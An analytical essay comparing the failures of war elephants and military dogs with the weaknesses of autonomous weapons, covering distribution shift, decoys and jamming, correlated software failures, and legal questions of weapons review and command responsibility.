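At the battle of Raphia, near Gaza, in 217 BC, Ptolemy IV of Egypt had 73 African elephants and Antiochus III, who ruled Syria and much of the Near East, had 102 Asian ones, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The figures come from the Greek historian Polybius, who wrote at least seventy years later. *Again on the Elephants of Raphia* (Schneider, 2016) quotes his account of the fight. A few of Ptolemy's elephants locked tusks with the enemy's and pushed forehead to forehead, while the men in the towers struck at one another with pikes, but most refused to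 fight. Polybius wrote that they could not stand the smell and trumpeting of the Indian elephants, and he supposed that the animals' size and strength frightened them too. They turned back into their own lines and forced Ptolemy's guard to give way, though Ptolemy still won the battle.

Historians doubt this explanation more than they doubt that the elephants fled. African savannah elephants are often larger than Indian ones, so Polybius seemed to have got the sizes wrong. In 1948 William Gowers, a former governor of Uganda, defended him by suggesting that Ptolemy's animals were forest elephants, a smaller African species. Many historians accepted this until a genetic survey found only savannah elephants in an Eritrean herd that probably descends from the population Ptolemy's hunters captured animals from. The survey used DNA that passes from mother to calf, and because females stay with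 their herd, forest elephant ancestors would probably have left a trace in it.

Schneider thinks Polybius chose an explanation his readers would find reasonable. Greeks had believed since Alexander's time that India's moist climate produced bigger animals. Onesicritus, a companion of Alexander who helped spread the idea, had probably never compared Indian elephants with African ones.

The remaining possible causes are smell, noise, weaker training and being outnumbered 102 to 73. The German historian Hans Delbrück, whom Schneider quotes, reported in 1920 that naturalists said African and Indian elephants get on very well. But the naturalists were presumably describing captive animals that had grown used to each other. If most of Ptolemy's elephants had never met an Indian one, their panic was also a result of distribution shift.

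The Romans prepared for Hannibal's elephants at Zama, in what is now Tunisia, in 202 BC. According to Polybius's *Histories*, Hannibal put more than eighty in front of his army to break up the Roman ranks. Roman infantry normally stood in a chequerboard pattern, with the second line covering the gaps in the first. The Roman general, Scipio, instead placed the units directly behind one another, so that open lanes ran through the army. He filled the gaps at the front with light troops and told them to retreat down the lanes, or sideways into the spaces between the lines of infantry, if they could not withstand the charge.

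When horns and trumpets sounded, some elephants got out of control and ran back into the Numidian cavalry on Hannibal's left. Masinissa, a Numidian king on the Roman side, took advantage of the confusion and drove that cavalry away. The other elephants charged the light troops and did considerable damage before they also panicked. Some ran harmlessly down the lanes, and others fled to the side under a hail of javelins. Later, the Roman and Numidian cavalry returned and attacked Hannibal's best infantry from behind, which decided the battle. The elephants' panic contributed to this, but Hannibal also lost the cavalry on his other wing to a straightforward Roman charge.

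Later writers give different causes for the panic. Livy, a Roman historian who wrote nearly two centuries after the battle, attributes it to the Romans' trumpets and shouting. Appian's *Punic Wars* attributes it to wounds from javelins thrown by horsemen who circled the elephants. In Appian's account, the elephants in the centre trampled Roman infantry, but the drivers on both wings took their unmanageable animals out of the fight. If he is right, the drivers kept more control than Polybius suggests.

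The History Herald doubts that Hannibal had eighty elephants. Carthage had no regular standing army, and the article argues that it would have sent many trained elephants with an earlier army against Scipio if it had owned that many. This is only a guess about what a government would have done. The peace terms that Polybius records required Carthage to hand over all its elephants, so the Romans must have believed that it had some, but the terms don't support the figure of eighty.

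### The chisel at the Metaurus

Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal had ten elephants at the battle of the Metaurus, in Italy, in 207 BC. Livy writes in *Book 27* of his history that the elephants at first threw the Roman front ranks into confusion. But as the fighting and shouting grew fiercer, nobody could control them, and they rushed about between the two armies like ships without rudders.

According to Livy, the drivers killed more of the elephants than the enemy did. The drivers carried a carpenter's chisel and a mallet. When an elephant ran wild among its own side, the driver set the chisel between its ears, where the head joins the neck, and drove it in as hard as he could. Livy says this was the quickest known way to kill so large an animal, and that Hasdrubal introduced it.

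Polybius's surviving account of the battle does not mention a chisel. He writes that the elephants stood in a crossfire of javelins and disordered both armies. Six died with the men on them. The other four broke through the lines, and the Romans captured them after their Indian drivers had abandoned them. If both writers are right, the drivers must have killed at least four of the six. A driver could have killed his elephant and then died, but that is not the most natural reading of Polybius.

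The evidence that drivers killed their own elephants at the Metaurus comes from Livy, but the method is plausible. Nearly six centuries later, the Roman soldier and historian Ammianus Marcellinus described Persian elephant drivers who had knives tied to their right hands for the same purpose. He also credited Hasdrubal with the idea, so he or his source had probably read Livy. But Ammianus had fought the Persians and may have seen the knives himself. Drivers would probably not have carried them unless they expected some elephants to get out of control.

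### How far to trust the ancient accounts

Polybius knew Laelius, who commanded the cavalry on Scipio's left at Zama, and names him as a witness to Scipio's character. Laelius may well have told him about the battle too, but as a close friend of Scipio he had reason to present the victory as the result of careful planning.

Romans came to believe that elephants did more harm to their own side than to the enemy, and they gave up war elephants after Julius Caesar's victory at Thapsus in 46 BC. Many surviving accounts of earlier battles were written after that, and Trautmann (2025), in *Alexander and the Elephants*, argues that their writers projected this belief onto the past. His main example is Curtius, a Roman historian whose Alexander tells his soldiers that he despises elephants. The real Alexander went to great trouble to collect them, and Seleucus, one of his officers, later obtained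 five hundred from India and used them successfully.

This criticism affects Livy, Appian and Curtius more than Polybius, who died decades before Thapsus. But Polybius's accounts do not support the Roman belief, because they describe elephants harming both armies at the Metaurus and hurting the Romans at Zama before the animals fled. Nobody counted how many men the elephants killed on each side.

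Modern observations suggest that elephants can get used to noise. Trautmann re-examines a 1936 book by the physiologist Francis Benedict, who repeated the Roman view as a fact about elephants. The elephant in Benedict's laboratory had lived in a city and was used to fire engines and elevated trains, but sudden movements behind her upset her. Benedict also described a circus herd that kept eating hay through a violent thunderstorm. A keeper at another circus said that a loose zebra might make his elephants pull up their stakes, and that one excited animal tended to excite the others.

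These elephants reacted more to unfamiliar or hidden things than to loud noise, which suggests that training them around battle sounds would have helped. It would not have made them completely reliable, since even police and cavalry horses with long training in ignoring loud noises sometimes bolt.

### Inborn behaviour that returns despite training

Trained animals can fail even when nothing frightens them. In their 1961 paper, *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, the American animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described failures that appeared in calm surroundings and got worse with practice. Both had studied under B. F. Skinner, the leading researcher on operant conditioning, and their company trained animals for shows and advertising. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

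In one case, trainers wanted a raccoon to put coins into a metal container. They first fed it for picking up a single coin, which it learned easily. Then they fed it only if it dropped the coin into the container. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and held it for several seconds before letting go. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the container without releasing them, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing increased over time, although it only delayed the food. Raccoons handle crayfish in much the same way before eating them.

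Pigs had a similar problem. They learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", but after some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them into the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. The Brelands named this "instinctive drift", because the trained behaviour drifted towards what the animal naturally does to get food.

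A likely explanation is that two kinds of learning conflicted. Operant conditioning rewarded the raccoon for letting go of the coin. But the coin also came just before food every time, so through Pavlovian conditioning the raccoon began to treat it like food, which a raccoon rubs and holds. Each reward strengthened the tendency to hold the coin along with the trained tendency to let go, so more practice could make the failure worse.

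The Brelands reported their experience as trainers, without control groups. They did not say what proportion of their animals drifted toward instinctive behavior, though a company that sold trained animals must have succeeded with most of them. None of the wartime records describes a clear case of such drift in a military dog. The Soviet anti-tank dogs would be the most likely candidates, because the tank signaled food to them.

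An American project on Cat Island, off the coast of Mississippi, failed for a different reason. William Prestre, a Swiss man living in New Mexico, had persuaded the army that dogs could recognise Japanese soldiers by smell, and that packs released on Pacific islands could attack the defenders. According to the National Park Service's *Uncle Sam Needs to Borrow Your… Dog?*, the army tested the theory on Nisei soldiers, Americans whose parents had come from Japan.

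About 25 of these soldiers spent the winter of 1942–43 on the project. They hid in the undergrowth, and trainers sent dogs to find and attack them. One of the men, Ray Nosaka, recalled that when a dog found him, the trainer fired a shot and Nosaka fell as if dead, with a piece of meat at his neck. The dog ate the meat and then licked his face. The dogs never became the attack packs that Prestre had promised, and the army ended the project in early 1943.

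Much of this failure had nothing to do with instinct. The dogs had no distinctive smell to learn, since there is no good reason to think that people of one nationality share one. Friendliness towards people may have played a part, since most of the army's dogs had been family pets. If Nosaka remembered correctly, the meat made matters worse by giving the dogs a good reason to like the men they were supposed to attack.

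### An enemy who looks for the failure

A trainer can estimate how often it will snow. An enemy who knows that the dogs cannot find mines under snow can wait for snow before laying them. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of ordinary situations and 60% of difficult ones. If one situation in ten is difficult, it fails 10.5% of the time overall, but an enemy who can make every situation difficult raises that to 60%. In the notation for distribution shift, nature supplies one set of field conditions, Q, with an expected error of e_Q(f). An enemy picks the worst Q from all the conditions he can afford to create, which we can call the set S:

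max e_Q(f), over all Q in S

The average result of a trial can be excellent even when this maximum is terrible. To estimate the maximum, testers have to search for failures as an enemy would.

An enemy who knows the animal is better able to find its weaknesses. When one of Alexander's former officers attacked the Greek city of Megalopolis with elephants in 318 BC, Damis, who led the defence, had already seen elephants in Asia. He buried wooden frames with upright spikes in the path of the attacking elephants. Some elephants could no longer move, and others killed many soldiers on their own side, though Trautmann suspects that a later writer may have added that last detail.

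According to Plutarch's life of the Roman general Marcellus, an officer called Flavius threw a whole elephant attack into confusion by wounding only one animal, in a battle against Hannibal in 209 BC. He stabbed the leading elephant with the spike of a standard, and it wheeled round into the one behind it.

The people of Megara reportedly drove burning pigs at the elephants of the Macedonian king Antigonus in about 266 BC. Antigonus afterwards had his drivers keep pigs among the elephants so that the elephants would get used to the squealing. The surviving accounts date from centuries later and may be embellished. This training resembles British battle inoculation, and it works only against tricks that somebody has thought of.

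Decoys, camouflage and jamming serve the same purpose against machines. Decoys make a system detect targets that aren't there, and camouflage hides real ones. Jamming drowns out the radio signals a weapon needs to navigate or communicate with its operator.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes an American trial in which simple tricks defeated a recognition system. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training the system to detect Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The account is second-hand, and the system was experimental and is now several years old, but the Marines did not need access to its software. They only needed the idea that the people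 in its training data had probably moved in ordinary ways.

Russian forces have tried something similar by laying car tyres on the wings of their bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on it. The tyres did not save the bombers on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases with small drones hidden in lorries. Its videos show drones descending on aircraft with tyres on their wings. Many of the drones were guided by human pilots, who could still recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

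Russia also sends cheap decoy drones along with its attack drones so that Ukrainian crews waste ammunition on them. On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 728 drones of both kinds in one night. It reported shooting down 296 and listed another 415, or 57%, as jammed or lost from radar. Jamming probably accounts for fewer than 415, because some decoys may have run out of fuel. Most of these drones fly to preset coordinates, so the figures are evidence of how well jamming disrupts navigation, not of how well decoys fool AI. The best recent evidence on strike drones with AI targeting is still the HX-2's trouble with jamming in Ukraine.

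Both armies have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and drones that steer themselves to the target after losing contact. The self-steering drones rely less on radio but more on image recognition, which makes camouflage and decoys more useful against them.

### What machines do instead of panicking

A machine does not panic when it loses its signal, but it has to do something, and engineers usually decide in advance what that will be. A drone may hover, land, fly back to its starting point or continue with its mission. Ukraine's security service said that some of its drones lost contact during the attack of June 2025 and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, barred unmanned semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets by themselves if they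 lost contact with their operators.

A drone that flies home after losing its signal looks rather like a dog that runs back to its trench. But engineers chose the drone's behaviour and can test it before the weapon enters service, whereas a handler finds out what a terrified dog will do when it happens.

But an enemy can also learn a default behavior and exploit it. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that his colleagues had jammed its communications so that it switched to autopilot. He said they then sent false satellite-navigation signals to make it land in Iran as if it were returning to base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and there is no public proof of the Iranian version.

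Unfamiliar images cause a less visible problem. Many classifiers turn their raw scores, z, into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, even if the object belongs to none of the categories. If the only categories are tank, truck and car, and a haystack gets scores of 4, 1 and 0, the classifier gives it a 94% probability of being a tank. People could see that a frightened elephant was out of control, but this system would seem to be working normally.

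Engineers can program the system to hold fire below a certain probability, or add a separate check for unfamiliar images. Raising the threshold reduces attacks on decoys but makes it easier for the enemy to protect real tanks, because camouflage only has to bring the probability below the threshold.

Machines are easier to correct than animals once someone has found the fault. Engineers can retrain one model and copy it to every weapon, while an army whose dogs fear shellfire has to retrain each dog. But the copies also share their faults, so an enemy who captures one drone and manages to extract its model can test it thousands of times in private, then use what he finds against all the others until the next update.

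## Whether an autonomous weapon is like a trained animal

If machines differ too much from animals, the history of trained animals is a poor guide to autonomous weapons. People who treat it as a guide rely, often without spelling it out, on this argument:

1. Trained animals failed in battle because battle differed from their training.
2. Engineers also train AI weapons on limited examples, and battle differs from those too.
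3. AI weapons are therefore liable to fail in similar ways.

### The argument from animals to machines

The claim about animals is too simple. Many of the Soviet dogs of 1941 were probably half-trained or out of practice, so their failures are weak evidence of how a well-trained dog reacts to new conditions. Writers are also more likely to remember elephants that trampled their own side than scout dogs that did their work.

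But the argument can hold even if the failures had different causes. In the American tests of 1975, the same well-practised dogs found most of the live mines in grass but few of them in snow. A change of conditions can therefore ruin a well-trained animal's performance. We can't tell from the records how often this happened in war.

One objection to comparing autonomous weapons with trained animals is that some of these weapons never learned from examples. The Phalanx gun on American warships, which can fire at incoming missiles by itself, largely follows rules that engineers wrote. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of such weapons, points out that many of them need only detect a radar signal or a certain speed and heading. Machines that do learn are also trained on far more examples than any dog.

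But written rules can also pick out the wrong object. The same article accepts that an anti-tank weapon might attack civilian construction vehicles that match its target profile. More training examples help only if they add the right variety. Shaya's radar networks, for example, failed at unfamiliar viewing angles. The claim is therefore sound for weapons trained to recognise their targets. It is partly true of weapons that follow written rules, because the engineers who wrote those rules also had a limited set of situations in mind.

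The step from animals to machines is the most doubtful part of the argument. Similar training need not lead to similar failures if something other than training caused the animals' failures. At least nine of the dogs in Vinogradsky's report were running from shellfire, which a drone does not fear. A drone also doesn't get hungry, and its trained behavior doesn't fade while its weights are frozen.

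If we set aside fear, hunger and forgetting, animals and machines share two causes of failure, and the argument from animals to weapons holds for these two. One is a change in what the nose or sensors receive, such as snow over a minefield or a new camera angle. The other is reliance on a proxy cue, such as the disturbed earth that attracted Romba's dogs or the landscape that Shaya's networks used.

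This defence makes the animal cases unnecessary for estimating failure rates. Engineers can measure directly how much worse a model gets at a new angle, and a test of the machine is better evidence about it than any animal case. The animal cases are more useful as a record of how armies behave when they depend on an agent they can't fully predict, which a laboratory test of a drone can't reveal. The Red Army credited its dogs with knocking out tanks that nobody had inspected, shortened the release distance, kept the dogs away from its own tanks and blamed the failures on the people in charge.

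### Crootof's four analogies

Lawyers use the comparison for a different purpose, which is to find existing rules they can extend to a new technology. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) considers four possible analogies and rejects them all.

Autonomous weapons are usually compared to either ordinary weapons or combatants, and the choice can prejudge whether they are lawful. Armies must distinguish between military targets and civilians. If an autonomous weapon is treated as a weapon, it is lawful as long as people can use it in a way that respects this rule. If it is treated more like a combatant, it has to make the distinction itself, and most experts in 2018 agreed that no machine could. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* now argues that machines can recognise uniforms, raised hands and soldiers laying down their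 arms.

Crootof noticed that both sides of the debate switch between comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers and comparing them with other weapons. Campaigners for a ban compare the machines with soldiers to argue that they will break the law, and with weapons to argue that states can ban them as they banned blinding lasers. Opponents compare them with weapons to argue that they are lawful, and with soldiers to argue that they will never kill out of anger or exhaustion. Crootof admits doing the same in her earlier work.

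| Analogy | What the law does | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Requires a review of the design and regulates its use | People build it, own it and switch it on | It selects targets, and may go on learning after the review |
| Combatant | Requires training in the law and punishes crimes | It acts without step-by-step direction | It has no common sense to apply a general rule with, and punishment cannot deter it |
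| Child soldier | Makes recruitment itself a war crime | It acts unpredictably and cannot form a criminal intent | The ban exists to protect children, and a machine needs no such protection |
| Animal | Contains almost no rules | Training shapes it, but it can still surprise its handler | There is little law to borrow, and people can reprogram a machine |

"In many ways, animals are the best analogy," Crootof writes. An animal acts on its own but cannot learn the laws of war or commit a crime. Armies manage its independence by training it and its unpredictability by limiting where they use it. The Soviet instructions of 1942 and 1943, for example, required regular practice and banned working alongside friendly tanks. Crootof also mentions a proposal by Heather Roff and David Danks for military liaisons who would work with autonomous weapons much as handlers work with animals.

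Crootof's test case is a war dog that accidentally carries its explosive under a school bus and kills civilians. Medieval courts might have tried the dog. The legal historian William Ewald, whom she cites, counted more than two hundred well-recorded animal trials in western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. One dog was imprisoned for a year, and several pigs were sentenced to death for killing infants. Nobody would try the dog today, but Crootof finds it unclear whether anyone else would be held responsible for what it did.

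She gives two main reasons for rejecting the analogy despite its strengths. One is that there is no international law of animal combatants to apply to machines. In *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a shorter version of her argument published by Just Security, she suggested filling this gap with a treaty on "unconventional warfighters". The absence of such law is a good reason not to look to animals for legal rules, but it has no bearing on whether dogs and drones fail in similar ways.

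The analogy also overstates a machine's independence. A dog always keeps some independence, whereas engineers can rewrite a weapon's software, its user can switch it to a mode in which a person approves each target, and an enemy can hack it. This objection holds over the life of a weapon but is weaker during an attack. When jamming cuts the link to a drone that is choosing its own target, the comparison is fair, because the operator cannot switch the drone's mode, just as the handler at Kursk could not call back a running dog.

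Crootof adds that thinking of one animal, or one soldier, makes it harder to imagine weapons that have no single body. A navy might connect sensors, drones and a central computer so that the whole network selects and attacks a target, though no single component does both. Malware has no body. Her point is good, and the example of the dogs doesn't help us understand either kind of weapon.

One of her footnotes uses the diesel story to explain the Soviet dogs' failure, citing an encyclopedia of weapons. Her legal argument doesn't depend on the story, but the footnote shows how easily a poorly supported story can enter the debate on autonomous weapons.

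### The legal status of military animals

In February 2014 the Taliban released a video of a British military dog they had captured in Afghanistan, and a spokesman hinted at a prisoner exchange. Nowrot (2015), in *Animals at War*, uses the incident to ask what legal status the dog had. It was not a prisoner of war, because only people can be combatants or prisoners. The Hague Regulations of 1907 group horses with weapons, letting captured soldiers keep their personal belongings "except arms, horses, and military papers".

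Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Military Animals in Armed Conflict* (2026) that the law of war still treats military animals as objects and property. An enemy may attack them if they contribute to military action, and may seize them as war booty. An animal used only to carry the wounded has the same protection as an ambulance. US domestic law goes further and requires the armed forces to treat their dogs "with dignity and respect" and to offer them for adoption in certain circumstances.

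Nowrot finds the legal position on the school bus clearer than Crootof does. In his view, the law attributes a violation to the people who deployed the animal and should have supervised it, just as it would with a weapon. A court should therefore examine those people's conduct, but whether it was criminal depends on what the handler and his commander knew.

Nowrot would like to give some animals, such as military dogs, their own legal status, which would protect them once they are wounded or captured but impose no duties on them. He sees no contradiction in this, because small children also have rights without being able to obey the law. He thought states might become more willing to discuss the idea once they had to decide how to treat autonomous weapons. In *Animals as War Weapons* (2022), Chris Jenks proposes pressing states that want limits on autonomous weapons to support similar limits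 on weaponised animals. Both writers use the debate about machines to improve the position of animals. Jenks thinks the comparison can also work the other way, since the law treats both animals and autonomous weapons as objects that cannot have obligations.

### Whether a mine-carrying dog would pass a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The treaty dates from 1977, so it did not apply to the Soviet dogs. According to the Lieber Institute article, no state has acknowledged that an animal can be a weapon or confirmed that it reviewed one. Jenks objects that states can't treat animals as objects without also treating an animal carrying a bomb as a weapon, which they would have to review.

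According to Crootof's summary of the law, a state reviewing a dog like those at Kursk would ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment, whether a specific treaty bans it, and whether anyone can use it discriminately. A few kilograms of explosive under a tank would raise no special difficulty on the first two questions. The dog's own suffering would not matter, because the rule against unnecessary suffering protects people.

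Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might be more of a problem, because it forbids booby-traps attached to or associated with "animals or their carcasses". A booby-trap is a device that goes off unexpectedly when someone approaches or disturbs something apparently harmless. In von Luck's account, soldiers tried to stroke a friendly dog just before it crawled under their vehicle and exploded, which comes close to this definition. But the lever was meant to be triggered by the vehicle, not the men, so a state could argue that the dog was not a booby-trap.

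The reviewers would probably spend most of their time on discrimination. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack:

- attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a method or means that cannot be directed at one;
- attacks with a method or means whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

In each case, the attack must also be of a nature to strike military targets and civilians without distinction.

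The dogs' best-known failures would not count, because a handler whose dog destroys a Soviet tank or runs back into a Soviet trench has harmed his own side but has not attacked civilians. The reviewers need to know whether the dog can tell a tank from a civilian vehicle. The training is concerning because Soviet trainers also fed their dogs under tracked tractors, and a dog that had learned to eat under a tractor might well have run to one on a collective farm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes almost the same error in its example of the anti-tank weapon and the construction vehicles.

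Much would then depend on where the army planned to use the dog. If a single tank crosses an open field 75 metres away, the handler can direct the dog at it about as well as a soldier can aim a simple rocket, if the dog doesn't panic. But if the tank is in a village street with three civilian lorries, all equally close and with their engines running, a dog that doesn't distinguish between large vehicles has one chance in four of reaching the tank. No known Soviet trial offered the dogs such a choice, so the reviewers would have to run one.

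They would also have to consider dogs that run away. Two of Vinogradsky's dogs disappeared, possibly with live charges on their backs. A stray dog may well head for a village looking for food, and its handler could no longer limit the effects of the charge. A timer that disarmed the charge after a few minutes would help. The Pentagon's law of war manual, which Crootof quotes, suggests a similar precaution for autonomous weapons.

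The dog would therefore probably pass if used with a timer against isolated vehicles in open country, and fail if used in towns. The bat bomb, an American project of the Second World War, would fail wherever it was used. The plan was to release bats carrying small incendiary bombs over Japanese cities. The bats would have roosted in whatever buildings they found, and nobody could have directed them to a factory instead of a house. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Pentagon's manual cites the bat bomb as a rare example of an inherently indiscriminate weapon.

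*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes the same approach to machines. It argues that the law mainly regulates attacks, not weapons, and that the question is whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. Its main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms but would also be expected to shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. The article concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker may even be obliged to choose it.

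Critics object that the drone would single out civilians, whereas a bomb kills them only because they are near the target. The article replies that the drone is not an agent and chooses nothing, and that the person who uses either weapon is attacking the headquarters. This reply is persuasive if the attacker can expect three to five deaths. But that figure has to come from tests, which measure the error under test conditions, e_P(f), while the actual number of deaths depends on the error in that building, e_Q(f). If the cleaners there wear green overalls, the drone may shoot all of them. The case for the drone therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that its tests resembled the mission.

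Crootof similarly argues that a state reviewing an autonomous weapon should test it in many situations and approve it only for those that are sufficiently similar. This is fairly easy for a weapon used in outer space, where conditions vary little, but hard for a vehicle that may go anywhere on land. She finds no precedent for reviewing a weapon that keeps learning after approval, and proposes short deployments, regular checks and resets, or a ban on such learning. The Soviet army had in effect adopted the first two for its dogs, with short spells at the front and regular practice, but it had no way to reset a dog.

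### The dispute over comparing robots with animals

Outside the law of war, the most direct criticism of the comparison is Johnson and Verdicchio's *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), which is about humanoid social robots, not weapons. In the University of Bergen's summary of their view, animals and robots can both be trained, can help or harm people, and can make people grow attached to them. But robots, unlike animals, do not suffer, so how we should treat animals is no guide to how we should treat robots.

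Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that when a robot causes harm, a court deciding liability should treat it as a manufactured product with some unpredictability and need not consider dogs or horses. Their reason is that people design every part of a robot, write its software and understand its circuits completely, while an animal trainer works with a creature that nobody designed.

The legal philosopher John Danaher disputes this in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019). He doubts that anyone understands a robot completely, since teams assemble it from parts and programs that others made, and some of its software is opaque even to experts. Detailed knowledge also doesn't automatically bring responsibility. Scientists have mapped the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but nobody thinks they must answer for what it does. The comparison with animals also helps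 to answer a manufacturer who pleads that its robot acted on its own, because the owner of a runaway horse can't escape liability that way.

Danaher has the better argument about knowledge, at least for machines that learn. An engineer can read every weight in a network and still not know that it recognises horses by a photographer's tag. Similarly, a trainer who watches a dog sit at a buried mine may not know which cue the dog is responding to. But Johnson and Verdicchio are right that design is an important difference. The Red Army had to accept that dogs fear explosions, whereas an army that orders a drone decides which sensors it has, what it does when it loses its signal and whether it can attack without approval. That army therefore bears more responsibility.

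Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, defends the comparison in her book *The New Breed* (2021). She argues that people tend to measure robots against humans, even though robots have very different abilities. She considers animals a better model because people have long used them for what they do well, such as horses for speed and pigeons for carrying mail, Science Friday reports. She also discusses the animal trials and, according to InsideHook, sees the same mistake repeated in a 2016 proposal by a European Parliament committee to make robots, rather than their makers, liable for harm.

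Darling and her opponents therefore agree that people must remain responsible for what robots do, but they disagree about whether comparing robots to animals makes this easier or harder to see. For weapons, Darling's view seems more convincing, because the usual alternative is to compare the machine to a soldier. A soldier can take the blame for what he does, whereas few people would excuse a handler because the dog made the decision.

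### Copying, replaying and testing to destruction

Copying one model into many weapons changes the risk even if it leaves the average result the same. Suppose an army sends out n agents, each of which fails with probability p. The expected number of failures is np, but how far the actual number is likely to stray from that depends on ρ, the correlation between the failures of any two agents:

Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

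With 100 agents and a failure rate of 5%, the army should expect five failures on average, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the agents fail independently (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 2, and there will seldom be more than ten failures. If they all fail together or not at all (ρ = 1), the standard deviation is about 22. Usually none fail, but one time in twenty all 100 do. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 7. Drones with the same software will rarely reach a correlation of 1, since each sees a slightly different scene, but a smoke screen or a new type of camouflage could affect them all. This is an inference from how copying software works, not from a recorded case of a whole fleet failing.

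Animals can also fail together when they all face the same conditions. Nolan and Gravitte's dogs, for example, did badly as a group in snow, so ρ should not be set to 0 for dogs, even though each has its own temperament and history. Dogs do differ in what they learn, as Romba's test with empty holes showed. A mixed pack therefore offers some protection against a wrong cue that only some of the dogs have learned, but hardly any against the weather.

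A machine's failure is easier to investigate than an animal's. If a drone records what its camera saw, engineers can run the same model on the same images as often as they like. They can remove the background, change the light or cover part of the target until the model's output changes, and so find the cue it relied on. Nobody could send one of the dogs of 1941 across the same field again without the shellfire. Engineers lose this advantage if the recording is lost, which can easily happen when a strike drone destroys itself on impact and jamming has stopped it from transmitting.

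Once engineers correct a fault, the weapon is no longer quite the one the state reviewed. Crootof reports complaints that states avoid reviews by presenting a new weapon as a small modification of an old one. Frequent software updates would make this easier.

An animal's capacity to suffer limits how people may test and control it. Danaher recalls the neuroscientist José Delgado, who implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped it mid-charge with a radio transmitter. Owners of dangerous animals could in principle do the same, but most people would think it cruel, while few would object to a remote switch in a drone. The testers at Kubinka still used guns and flamethrowers on their dogs. Engineers can burn, jam and shoot down as many drones in tests as they can pay for, so an army that sends an AI weapon into battle without such tests has less excuse than the Red Army had.

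## Command responsibility for an agent that cannot be blamed

An army may deserve blame for sending an untested weapon into battle, but a criminal court can convict only individuals of specific crimes. If a dog or a drone kills civilians whom nobody told it to attack, lawyers often turn to command responsibility. This doctrine makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control. It was made for human armies and fits animals and machines badly, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which an animal or machine cannot do.

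### The elements of command responsibility

Courts developed command responsibility in trials after the Second World War, and states wrote it into Additional Protocol I in 1977. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach of the laws of war does not absolve his superiors if they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that he was committing or going to commit it, and they did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

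The International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* (1998) made this failure a basis for punishing individuals. Under its Article 28, a prosecutor of a military commander has to prove that:

- someone under the commander committed a crime that the court can try;
- the commander had effective control over that person;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the person was committing the crime or about to;
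- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.

The crime must also result from the commander's failure to control his forces properly. Earlier tribunals did not require a direct causal link, according to the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*.

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime, whatever the superior's formal rank. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The standard for military commanders is stricter, and the ICRC warns that a commander who fails to keep himself informed can also be liable. The Soviet instruction of 1942 required reports only of successes. A commander who gave such an order today could hardly use his ignorance of the failures as a defense.

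Command responsibility requires commanders to take only the measures within their power. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, of crimes that his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not given enough consideration to the limits on what he could do about soldiers in another country. If nobody can recall an agent after its release, a commander has to take the important measures beforehand.

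### Other ways to answer for an attack

Command responsibility is one of several ways in which people or states can answer for an attack, and they require different proof.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What the accuser has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| For one's own attack | Whoever carried out or ordered it | The act and a guilty state of mind, usually intent and knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, and the superior's control, knowledge and failure to act |
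| Military discipline | Any member of the armed forces | A breach of an order or duty, which need not be a crime |
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by its forces, whether or not any individual is guilty |

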